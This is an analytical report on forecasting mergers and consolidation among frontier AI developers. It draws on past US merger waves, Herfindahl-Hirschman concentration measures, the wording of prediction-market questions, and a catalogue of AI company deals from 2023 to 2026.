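# Forecasting consolidation of frontier AI using the history of merger waves

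## Merger waves and the companies that build frontier AI

A merger joins two companies into one. In an acquisition, or takeover, one company buys all of another, or enough of its shares to control it. The two are legally different, but economists usually count them together and call both mergers.

Mergers happen at an uneven pace. A merger wave is a period in which far more mergers happen, in one industry or the whole economy, than a steady rate would produce. The threshold is "far more" because luck alone produces some busy years. If an industry averages two mergers a year and each deal happens independently of the others, about one year in nineteen will bring five or more. Eight or more would happen about once in nine hundred years, so if an industry sees eight in a single year, something is almost certainly pushing its firms to combine at the same time.

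An economy-wide wave appears in the total number of deals across all industries. In an industry wave, many firms in one line of business combine within a few years, sometimes while the rest of the economy is quiet. Economy-wide waves consist largely of several industry waves that happen to coincide. Industry waves are more useful to a forecaster because the United States has had dozens of them and only about half a dozen economy-wide waves. They also need more care, because a wave among the leading AI companies might consist of only two or three deals. Five companies can merge at most four times before one remains.

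In *A Century of Corporate Takeovers*, Martynova and Renneboog surveyed research on the five completed American merger waves and described a sixth that had been building since mid-2003. They wondered whether the credit crisis would end it early, and it did.

| US wave | What it was about | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 1895–1904 | Rival manufacturers merged into near-monopolies | Share prices crashed around 1903–05 |
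| 1920s | Smaller firms outside those monopolies merged to compete with them | The crash of 1929 |
| 1960s | Companies bought unrelated businesses and became conglomerates | The oil crisis and recession of 1973 |
| 1980s | Hostile bids and debt-financed buyouts broke many conglomerates up | The crash of 1987 |
| 1990s | Firms in the same industry combined, often across borders | The share-price collapse of 2000 |
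| Mid-2000s | Cross-border combinations resumed, mostly by friendly agreement | The credit crisis of 2007–08 |

On their own, the dates of past merger waves are little help in forecasting when the next will come. Martynova and Renneboog cite work from 1993 in which Golbe and White fitted a series of sine curves to the deal counts and matched the peaks and troughs well. But the peaks came roughly thirty, forty, twenty and ten years apart, and a flexible enough curve will fit a handful of waves after the fact.

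### The developers in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its day. Five American companies lead, followed by a larger group in France, Canada and China.

| Developer | Who owns or controls it | How it pays for training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Listed; its seven co-founders hold just over half of the stockholder votes | Share sales, suppliers' investments, sales of its Claude models |
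| OpenAI (US) | Private, under a nonprofit foundation; Microsoft has a large stake | Private funding rounds, borrowing, sales of ChatGPT |
| Google (US) | Part of Alphabet, a listed company whose founders hold about half of the votes | Profits from advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta (US) | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Advertising profits, borrowing |
| SpaceX, with xAI (US) | Listed; Elon Musk controls it | SpaceX's share sale, its rocket and satellite business |
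| Mistral (France) | Private; founders and investors, among them the chip-equipment maker ASML | Funding rounds, sales to companies and governments |
| Cohere (Canada) | Private; founders and investors, among them Nvidia | Funding rounds, sales to companies and governments |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private; its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it | Money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and state support |
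| Alibaba (China) | Listed | Profits from online retail and cloud computing |
| ByteDance (China) | Private; founder, staff and outside investors | Advertising profits from its video apps |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Private; its investors include Alibaba | Funding rounds |
| Zhipu and MiniMax (China) | Both listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Share sales |

Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work out of older, very profitable businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such business and depend on outside funding, so their ownership is more complicated and changes faster.

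Anthropic went public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of about $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company, and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven firms. Most of those firms make chips or memory, and two, Google and Microsoft, are rivals in AI. Amazon now owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and neither holding carries a vote.

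Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters to a company that the co-founders organised. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the business elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Whether or not that interpretation is right, nobody can buy Anthropic at any price without the founders' consent.

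OpenAI is still private. After a restructuring in October 2025, its controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, as 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that logs AI companies' conduct, noted at the time. The 2026 funding rounds have probably changed both shares. The foundation's equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

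OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and went back to investors in the autumn. Deutscher (2026) described the first part of the autumn round in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, with up to $9 billion still to come and a stock-market listing planned for 2027. A month later OpenAI had extended the round, according to Pritchard (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, citing the Financial Times.

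xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, used to be in the same position. Early in 2026 it merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, and so gained the use of a much larger balance sheet, as Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) explained. SpaceX then raised a record sum from investors in the summer, according to an article on the brokerage site Webull. It also earns money from a competitor. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found agreements in Anthropic's prospectus to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029.

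Mistral, Cohere and the younger Chinese companies have far less money, but several have government support. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) describes governments that treat domestic developers as national infrastructure: China subsidises DeepSeek and others, South Korea has a programme of about $390 million for local companies, and Canada and France combine subsidies with strategic investment. A developer with such support may survive long after a purely commercial one would have sold.

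### Why frontier models need so much capital

Training a model means running many thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months to set the billions of numbers inside it. The developer pays for the whole run before it sells any answers, and soon has to pay for another because rivals' newer models overtake the result. An extra copy of an ordinary computer program costs almost nothing, but every question to an AI model occupies a chip for a time, so the developer's costs rise with sales.

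Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, its largest operating expense, against revenue of $11.6 billion. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) quotes a filing that calls building and scaling frontier intelligence one of the most "capital-intensive endeavors in history".

The same article treats Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year as a sign of how much it was spending, which cannot be right if the company's largest operating expense was $5.6 billion in a quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to the accounting for notes Anthropic had issued that convert into shares. As the shares gained value, the company had to record the notes as a bigger liability. On his reading, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over those six months and still had $131 billion of the $141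 billion it had raised.

Developers' heavier burden is the computing they have reserved years ahead, often on terms that oblige them to pay even if customers never come. On such terms, Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, according to Lichtenberg. Forlini puts Anthropic's total commitments at $542–567 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that rate, the commitments equal between eight and twelve years of revenue, although some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years.

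OpenAI's finances look more stretched than Anthropic's. Deutscher cites a July count of more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments, and Axios gave a broader figure of $1.4 trillion in February. Those equal about 13 and 28 years of revenue at OpenAI's annualised rate of about $50 billion. OpenAI also needs more of the money up front because it buys more of its own chips and servers, while Anthropic mostly rents. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, but warns that the two companies keep their accounts differently.

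### Why people expect consolidation

Consolidation means, roughly, fewer independent developers or a larger share for the biggest ones. The usual argument for expecting it is that only a few companies can raise the hundreds of billions of dollars needed, so the others fall behind and then sell themselves, lose their staff to a larger company or close.

In February 2026, S&P Global's analysts reviewed the 14 start-ups that had seemed to lead generative AI two years earlier. By valuation, nine had stalled and newer companies had overtaken them. The analysts expected large companies to acquire many of the mid-tier start-ups for their staff. They also warned that if demand slows or prices fall, chips the leaders bought with borrowed money would no longer bring in enough revenue to cover their cost, and the leaders might have to raise money on bad terms or merge.

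So far the leaders have had much less trouble raising money than that analysis implied. It described equity as having become "prohibitively expensive" and mentioned a projected valuation of $300 billion for Anthropic at a listing. Nine months later investors paid $119.5 billion for new and existing shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A company that can raise money on that scale has no need to sell itself. The slow progress of OpenAI's autumn round hints that investors' demand has limits, but OpenAI was still asking for, and partly getting, a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The evidence for consolidation is stronger among mid-tier companies than among the leaders.

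Part-ownership further complicates the forecast. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that the large technology companies hold their growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as a hedge on their own AI work, and stop short of control only because control would raise red flags. These stakes could be the first stage of a takeover or, equally, a substitute for one. Amazon already has a seventh of Anthropic's shares, a long supply contract and a fee on Claude sales through its cloud, without needing a competition authority to approve a merger. Either way, when rivals are also one another's suppliers and shareholders, trouble at one spreads to others, and several might need rescuing at once.

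### How a forecaster goes about it

The first step in forecasting consolidation is to replace "Will AI consolidate?" with a question that two people would be sure to score the same way, such as whether a named company will lose its independence by a named date.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable cases. Forecasters start with it, then consider what is special about the case at hand. In a small example from S&P Global's retrospective, three of the ten best-funded generative AI start-ups at the beginning of 2024 had gone bankrupt, lost their core staff to a larger company or become hollow shells about two years later. That is a base rate of 30% over two years, or about 16% a year if the risk was constant.

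The example also shows how easily a base rate can mislead. If the event is "stalled" instead of "collapsed or absorbed", the same retrospective gives a rate of nine out of 14, or 64%. The sample of ten is also so small that a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have produced three out of ten. The result also depends heavily on the choice of comparable cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Most of the companies in this example were young and short of revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI were also included, and neither has come close to disappearing, so a rate drawn from the whole group probably overstates the risk to them.

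Forecasters should estimate the base rate of mergers before considering why companies merge, because a persuasive explanation makes it hard to count fairly afterwards. The next step is to choose an explanation of why mergers cluster, such as an industry shock, easy credit or high share prices, and test it on industries whose outcome is known. Railroads, telecoms and internet companies are useful tests because, like AI developers, they spent heavily before revenue arrived. If the explanation holds up, the forecaster can use it to choose indicators to watch, such as developers' borrowing costs. Finally, the forecaster adjusts the base rate according to those indicators and records a probability of consolidation by a specific date.

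## Deciding what counts as consolidation

Whether the AI industry has consolidated depends on which events count and how the forecaster measures them. Suppose that by 2028 a cloud company has bought one developer, another has lost its senior researchers to a rival, and the largest developer's market share has fallen. Two people could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the industry has consolidated.

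### Six outcomes

Most people think of consolidation as a merger between two frontier developers. A larger company can also buy a developer, as SpaceX did with xAI. If the buyer had no AI models before, the number of developers in the industry stays the same.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company, so the start-up still legally exists. These deals have already caused trouble for people who write forecasting questions. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events. The creator of its question *Which AI tech companies will be acquired for more than $1B* described Google's 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI as a "very strange quasi-acquisition".

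A developer can fail, or stop training frontier models and switch to another business, perhaps selling applications built on a rival's model. It can also come to depend on a cloud or chip company that owns part of it and supplies its computing. The American competition authorities recognise in their merger guidelines that an investor may be able to influence a company without majority control, as the National Law Review explains. A government can also arrange a merger, or put several developers' research under one management while their shareholders stay the same.

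The three common measures of consolidation are the number of developers, a concentration index calculated from their market shares, and the number of mergers. Only a merger of two frontier developers reliably changes all three.

| Outcome | Does the number of developers fall? | Does the concentration index rise? | Does the merger count rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frontier developers merge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
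| A larger company buys a developer | Only if subsidiaries do not count | Only if the buyer already sells models | Yes |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Only if the start-up stops training | Not until customers move | No |
| Failure or withdrawal | Yes | Usually, once customers have moved to rivals | No |
| Dependence through minority stakes | No | No | No |
| Merger arranged by a government | Yes, unless the companies stay formally separate | Yes, unless the companies stay formally separate | Only if ownership changes |

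Any count of developers also depends on which companies are on the list. One merger would cut a list of five leading companies by a fifth. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model providers, and the same merger would cut that list by less than 3%.

None of the three measures captures dependence through minority stakes, which is already extensive. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic. Cen and colleagues tried to measure this dependence by extracting investments, supply contracts and partnerships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The tenth of companies with the most ties accounted for about 80% of all ties, and Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI were the most connected in investment during the first half of 2026. But the method counts reported ties without weighing their size, so a small research partnership can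 count as much as a contract worth billions. It can show who is connected to whom, but not whether a supplier could dictate what a developer does.

### How the index works

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. With shares s₁ to sₙ in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 100² = 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and near zero when the market has many tiny firms. Because shares are squared, a firm with 30% of the market adds nine times as much to the index as a firm with 10%.

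Five firms with market shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of their squared shares) of 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. Dividing 10,000 by 2,250 gives about 4.4, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. If the two smallest firms merge, their combined 25% share contributes 625 instead of 225 + 100 = 325, so the index rises by 300 to 2,550. In general, a merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, which here is 2 × 15 × 10. A merger of the two largest firms would raise it by 1,500.

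A failure can raise the index by more than a merger. If the smallest firm closes and its customers spread across the other four in proportion to their size, the index reaches about 2,654, because most of those customers go to firms that were already large. The index can also fall when a dominant firm fails, even though fewer firms remain. With one firm at 60% and four at 10%, the index is 4,000. If the leader closes and its customers spread in the same way, the index drops to 2,500.

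American authorities use the index to decide which mergers look suspicious. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can then try to rebut the presumption with evidence. The merger of the two smallest firms in the example would be presumed illegal under the 1,800 threshold. A market with five firms has an index of at least 2,000, so any market with five or fewer firms is highly concentrated by this standard.

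These thresholds date from December 2023. From 2010 until then, they were 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In February 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told his staff that the 2023 guidelines would stay in use until the agencies adopted a revision. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes the guidelines as still shaping merger review.

Some recent work on AI still uses the old threshold for high concentration. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the concentration index for paid use of language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", but it is highly concentrated under the current guidelines. The shares are hard to check because the three datasets Du describes contain prices and model characteristics but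 no sales figures.

### Which market?

The choice of market matters more than the choice of threshold. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each step in producing AI, from minerals to finished models, using the latest figures available in July 2026.

| Market | What the shares measure | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Usage by provider | 1,149 | 8.7 |
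| Developers of frontier models, 2025 | Models released | About 490 | 20 |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | Revenue | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Home countries of frontier developers, 2026 | Models released | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | Output, 90% of it from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate about concentration in AI focuses mostly on the least concentrated part of the industry. The evidence for high concentration in chips is strong, since one or two companies do almost all the work at several steps. The evidence for low concentration among model developers is much weaker.

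OpenRouter is a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. Its largest provider had 19% of usage in July, and no other reached 16%. But the data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and companies' direct purchases from Anthropic, and programmers who choose a routing service probably switch between models more than most customers do. The shares also measure usage, not sales. Du's price classes run from under $0.50 to over $5 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so a provider of cheap models can have a large share of usage but a small share of sales. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had about 66% of activity on the platform.

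OpenRouter's shares also change quickly. In the platform's own ranking for October (OpenRouter, 2026), use of one MiniMax model grew more than tenfold in a week. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the platform's traffic, found that two DeepSeek models at first accounted for more than half of the use of open models, but a year later no single model had over a quarter. An index calculated from one week of data in July could be quite different by September.

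By a rough calculation, the index would probably be much higher if it measured revenue instead of usage. Anthropic now earns about $17 billion a quarter and OpenAI about $12.5 billion, so their squared shares alone would put a revenue index above 1,800 unless all other developers together sold more than about $20 billion. Nobody outside Google knows exactly what its models earn, because it sells them together with search and cloud services, but a revenue index of 1,149 would require the rest of the market to be larger than Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

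The index of 490 for frontier developers is based on a count of model releases, so a company that releases ten variants of a small model gets ten times the share of one that releases a single leading model. The 2025 sample contains 164 "frontier" models, far more than a handful of leading companies would produce, so the word covers a much wider group there than in most discussions of AI. If two developers with 5% each merged, the index would rise by only 50. Grouping the same data by country makes the index more than ten times as high, because almost all the models come from the United States and China. That figure is provisional because it is based on 23 models released by July.

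The cloud figure includes cloud services unrelated to AI and uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity. It leaves out the chips that Google and Meta run for their own models. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped being an independent company, the cloud index might not change.

When market shares are hard to measure, American authorities may count significant competitors instead. Counting competitors suits frontier AI better for now, and it is easier to turn into a forecasting question, because a named company's loss of independence is easier to verify than a change in its market share.

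### One real question

Manifold's *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?* takes this approach. It resolves yes if any two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google AI (DeepMind), xAI and Meta AI merge by 31 December 2027. A merger is defined as a transaction that leaves "a single combined entity under unified ownership and control". In late 2025 the market probability was 9%.

The short list keeps the question clear, but the industry could consolidate substantially and the answer could still be no. If Microsoft bought OpenAI or Amazon bought Anthropic, the answer would be no because neither buyer is on the list. It would also be no if xAI closed or if OpenAI bought Mistral.

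The test for a merger is less clear. Partnerships, joint ventures, minority stakes and hiring deals "alone do not necessarily count", but anything that is clearly "a merger in all but name" does. The creator decides which deals count. If Meta licensed xAI's Grok models and hired most of the people who built them, fair-minded judges could easily disagree about whether that was only a hiring deal or also a merger in all but name. Google's stake in Anthropic would raise a similar problem if it grew and gained votes, since the rules give no percentage at which a stake becomes control.

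Developers could even merge their efforts without a transaction. Some have considered promising to stop competing with a rival that is close to building human-level AI, and to help it instead. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) was about which developers would have such a promise in place at the start of 2025. It resolved yes for OpenAI and no for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If OpenAI acted on the promise, or if a government ordered two developers to pool their research, the Manifold creator would have to decide whether two companies with separate owners had merged.

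The list also includes xAI but not SpaceX, its new parent. SpaceX buying Anthropic should presumably count, but the wording does not cover it. The creator of another Manifold question, on whether xAI would go public, had to add a rule that a SpaceX listing would count if the two companies merged.

The last difficulty is timing. The two companies must have announced the merger, and it must be complete or "substantially underway" by the deadline. If doubts remain about whether it will go ahead, the question resolves no. If Google agreed to buy Anthropic in October 2027, the question could still resolve no because competition authorities had not finished their review. But in a question on the betting site Polymarket about a purchase of OpenAI, which Struct reproduces, a signed agreement counts even if the deal later collapses. Accrue's *Which companies will be acquired before 2027?* applies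 the same rule to a list of companies. The probabilities on these markets are not comparable until a forecaster adjusts for this difference.

### A model question

The following question covers five of the six outcomes and leaves dependence through minority stakes to a question of its own.

*Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceX cease to be an independent frontier developer?*

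1. The answer is yes if any of these events takes effect by the deadline for at least one of the five:
   - Another company gains more than half of its votes or the right to appoint most of its board.
   - Another company licenses its models and, within six months, hires its chief executive or the head of its AI research.
   - It announces that it has stopped training general-purpose models, or goes twelve months without releasing a new one that it trained itself.
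   - A government puts its model training under the same management as another developer's.
2. A deal that the companies have signed but not completed does not count. A forecaster therefore has to allow for the time that merger review takes, and a deal signed late in 2028 will probably come too late.
3. The question follows the business that trains the models. A new name or a new parent company makes no difference if the same people keep control, even if the first rule would otherwise apply. A merger of SpaceX with Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, would not count as long as Musk controlled the result, but a sale of the xAI business to Meta would.
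4. Minority stakes, supply contracts and joint ventures do not count. A suitable companion question is whether Amazon or Google will own more than 20% of Anthropic at the end of 2028, which Anthropic's filings as a listed company should settle.
5. Company filings and official announcements take priority over news reports. Cen and colleagues found that press accounts of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI in February 2026 ranged from roughly $20 billion to "up to $100 billion". Where no filing exists, two news organisations must have confirmed the event independently.
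6. Whoever scores the question also records which event happened and who the other company was, so that the same record can settle narrower questions, such as whether two of the five merged with each other.

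## Deals among AI developers since 2023

Between November 2023 and early December 2026, no two frontier developers merged. Large technology companies and chipmakers absorbed several smaller developers, mostly through licence-and-hire deals. A richer company acquired xAI, a leading American developer, but Elon Musk controlled both companies.

The table sorts the best-known deals, talks and failures by the six outcomes. It covers every change of parent company among the leading American developers but only a selection of deals among smaller firms, so it cannot show how often small AI companies are sold. Most values come from press reports, because private companies rarely publish prices. Where a value is for the combined company, the smaller partner's price was much lower.

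| Outcome | Date | Companies | Reported value | Form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger of two frontier developers | Nov 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic | None | Approach by OpenAI's board | Anthropic declined |
| | Feb 2025 | Elon Musk's investor group, OpenAI | $97.4 billion | Bid for the controlling nonprofit | OpenAI refused |
| Purchase by a larger company | Mar 2025 | xAI, X | $33 billion for X | Share swap | Complete |
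| | Jun 2025 | Meta; Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Perplexity | None | Talks | No formal offers |
| | Feb 2026 | SpaceX, xAI | $1.25 trillion combined | Share swap | Complete |
| | May 2026 | Anthropic, Stainless | Over $300 million | Outright purchase | Complete |
| | May 2026 | Mistral, Emmi AI | Undisclosed | Purchase | Announced in May |
| | Jun 2026 | SpaceX, Cursor | $60 billion | Outright purchase | Closing was due by September |
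| | Sep 2026 | Cohere, Aleph Alpha | $20 billion combined | Merger | Signed, awaiting approval |
| | Sep 2026 | AMD, World Labs | $8.2 billion | Purchase with AMD shares | Signed, awaiting approval |
| | Oct 2026 | Nvidia, Reflection AI | None | Early talks | No deal announced |
| | Oct–Dec 2026 | Tesla, SpaceX | $3.4 trillion combined | Talks | Ended on 7 December |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Mar 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | $650 million | Licence, chief executive and staff | Complete |
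| | Jun 2024 | Amazon, Adept | Undisclosed | Licence, founders and staff | Complete |
| | Aug 2024 | Google, Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Licence, founders and staff | Complete |
| | Jul 2025 | Google, Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Licence, chief executive and staff | Complete |
| | Dec 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | $20 billion | Licence, chief executive and staff | Agreed; Groq continues |
| | Mar 2026 | Meta, Dreamer | Undisclosed | Licence, founders | Complete |
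| | May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Contextual AI | $80–90 million | Licence, over 20 researchers | Agreed; Contextual AI continues |
| | 2026 | Nvidia, Poolside | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | Licence, 109 job offers | Agreed; Poolside continues |
| Failure or withdrawal | Oct 2026 | Character.AI | Over $52 million for its assets | Bankruptcy and auction | Sale before the court |
| Dependence through minority stakes | Jun 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | $14.3 billion | Stake of about 49%, chief executive hired | Continuing |
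| | Oct 2025 | Microsoft, OpenAI | $135 billion | Stake of about 27% | Continuing, probably diluted |
| | Nov 2026 | Amazon and Google, Anthropic | About $420 billion | Non-voting stakes, 28% together | Continuing |
| Merger arranged by a government | | No known case | | | |

### Attempts to join frontier developers

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. While looking for a successor, the directors asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take the job and perhaps merge the two companies. He declined both, according to *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Dastin and Dugar, 2023).

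Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was on the board at the time, testified about the talks two years later. The Information reports that he said Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". He opposed the merger and recalled that other directors were more supportive, according to CTech, but the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised "practical obstacles". Marketing AI Institute suggests these were probably the two companies' complicated agreements with their investors. It also reports that Helen Toner, a director whom Sutskever named as a supporter of the merger, disputed his account.

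Microsoft came closer than Anthropic to absorbing OpenAI. Altman and other senior people agreed to join Microsoft, and nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened to quit. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models, so if the staff had followed Altman, it would have had the technology and the people without buying the company. Altman returned to OpenAI within days. The crisis began with a dispute among directors at a company that had no trouble raising money, so a forecast based only on finance would have missed it.

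In February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk and backed by xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, announced that the board had unanimously rejected the bid. Both attempts failed because the people who controlled the target refused, and Anthropic's founders can still refuse a deal.

### Richer parents

Musk has had more success combining his own companies. In March 2025, xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, in a share swap that Musk said valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. All three companies were private and controlled by Musk, so outside shareholders had little say on price.

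A merger of Tesla and SpaceX proved harder, because both were listed by then. Each company appointed a special committee, a group of directors who negotiate for the other shareholders when one person has an interest on both sides. On 7 December 2026, SpaceX announced that the companies had been "unable to reach agreement on price and other terms", according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). CBS News' *Tesla and SpaceX end merger talks* (2026) also attributes the failure to valuation. Tesla's shares fell 8.7% as the talks ended, which suggests that its shareholders had expected to gain from the deal.

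In April 2026, SpaceX secured the right either to buy Cursor, a popular AI coding assistant, or to pay $10 billion to work with the company. In June, a week after its stock-market debut, it chose to buy Cursor for $60 billion (WTOP, 2026). One attraction was Cursor's large base of professional programmers. The purchase gives SpaceX new customers for its models but leaves the number of frontier developers unchanged.

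Chipmakers have become buyers too. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, makes models that generate 3D worlds. It started adapting its models to AMD's chips in 2025, and in September 2026 it announced that it had agreed to join AMD, with Li as chief scientist (World Labs, 2026). AMD is paying about $8.2 billion in its own shares, according to gen-ai.news' *AMD is acquiring AI company World Labs* (2026). McCallion expected the deal to close by the end of the year (*AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs*, 2026).

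Nvidia may be moving the same way with Reflection AI, another young developer. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, described early talks in October, citing the Financial Times. Reflection AI also depends on Nvidia chips, which it pays SpaceX $150 million a month to use in a deal worth about $6.3 billion by 2029, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026). Nvidia's $800 million stake equals a little more than five months of those payments.

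In these two cases, a supply contract or minority stake came before the purchase or the talks. The largest stakes have not led to takeovers so far. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic in 2023, but none has publicly bid for the whole company. Price is one likely reason, since Anthropic's value at its listing was about 180 times what AMD is paying for World Labs.

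### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models, is a good example because the terms described in a letter to Poolside's investors became public. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* gives the details.

1. **The buyer pays the start-up for a licence.** Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for the software that Poolside used to build its models. The licence is non-exclusive, which means that Poolside can keep using the software and can license it to others.
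2. **The buyer offers jobs to the people it wants.** Nvidia made offers to 109 of Poolside's staff. They would leave one employer and join another, as in any change of job.
3. **The start-up can pass the fee on to its shareholders.** It may pay a dividend or buy back their shares, so that investors receive something close to the proceeds of a sale. Employees benefit if they own shares. Those who own few shares and get no job offer may receive very little.
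4. **The start-up carries on with whatever is left.** Poolside keeps its three founders. Nvidia is also investing $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which would buy a stake of nearly 8%.

Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition". Other start-ups lost their leaders to larger companies. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, and hired its chief executive, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia to licence Groq technology, hire executives* (2025). Groq kept its cloud business under a new chief executive. In July 2025, Google hired the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, after Windsurf's planned sale to OpenAI fell through. The start-up Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf within days.

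Journalists and companies sometimes describe these deals differently. Groq called its agreement with Nvidia a licence, but DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia seals tech licensing deal with AI startup Groq, hires key execs* notes that CNBC reported a $20 billion acquisition. Forecasters who count acquisitions from headlines will get a different total from those who use company announcements.

Buyers like to license a company's technology and hire its researchers partly because this avoids merger review. A company making an acquisition above a certain size must notify the American authorities and wait before completing it. Chen explains in *Four Frontier Lab Acqui-Hires in Eight Days* that a licensing and hiring deal does not trigger this requirement. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein, quoted by DealStreetAsia, thought Nvidia's non-exclusive licence might "keep the fiction of competition alive".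 By the end of 2025, regulators had examined several of these deals but had not undone any.

Avoiding merger review cannot be the only reason buyers choose licences over acquisitions. Google DeepMind's deal with Contextual AI, which builds systems that answer questions from a company's own documents, cost $80–90 million. The American threshold for notification was already $126.4 million in 2025, so Google could probably have bought the whole company at that price without notifying anyone. A licence also lets the buyer leave behind products, debts and staff it does not want.

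The main drawback of a non-exclusive licence for the buyer is that rivals can still license the technology. By contrast, Anthropic bought Stainless outright in May 2026. Stainless made the code libraries that programmers use to connect their software to AI models, and its customers included OpenAI and Google. Chen reports that Anthropic is closing the service that generated those libraries, so its rivals will have to build their own or find another supplier.

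A company can fail after a larger developer hires away its leaders, as Character.AI did. Google paid it a licence fee of $2.7 billion in 2024, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026), and hired its founders. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). By then it estimated its assets at only $50–100 million.

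Character.AI named two winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). One bid more than $32 million for the chatbot platform, brand and models, and Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Together the bids come to about 2% of what Google paid. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) links the platform's buyer to a New York investment firm and gives 7–8 December as the date of the court hearing on the sales. A base rate should count Character.AI's two rows in the table as one exit, preferably dated to 2024, when the company lost its founders.

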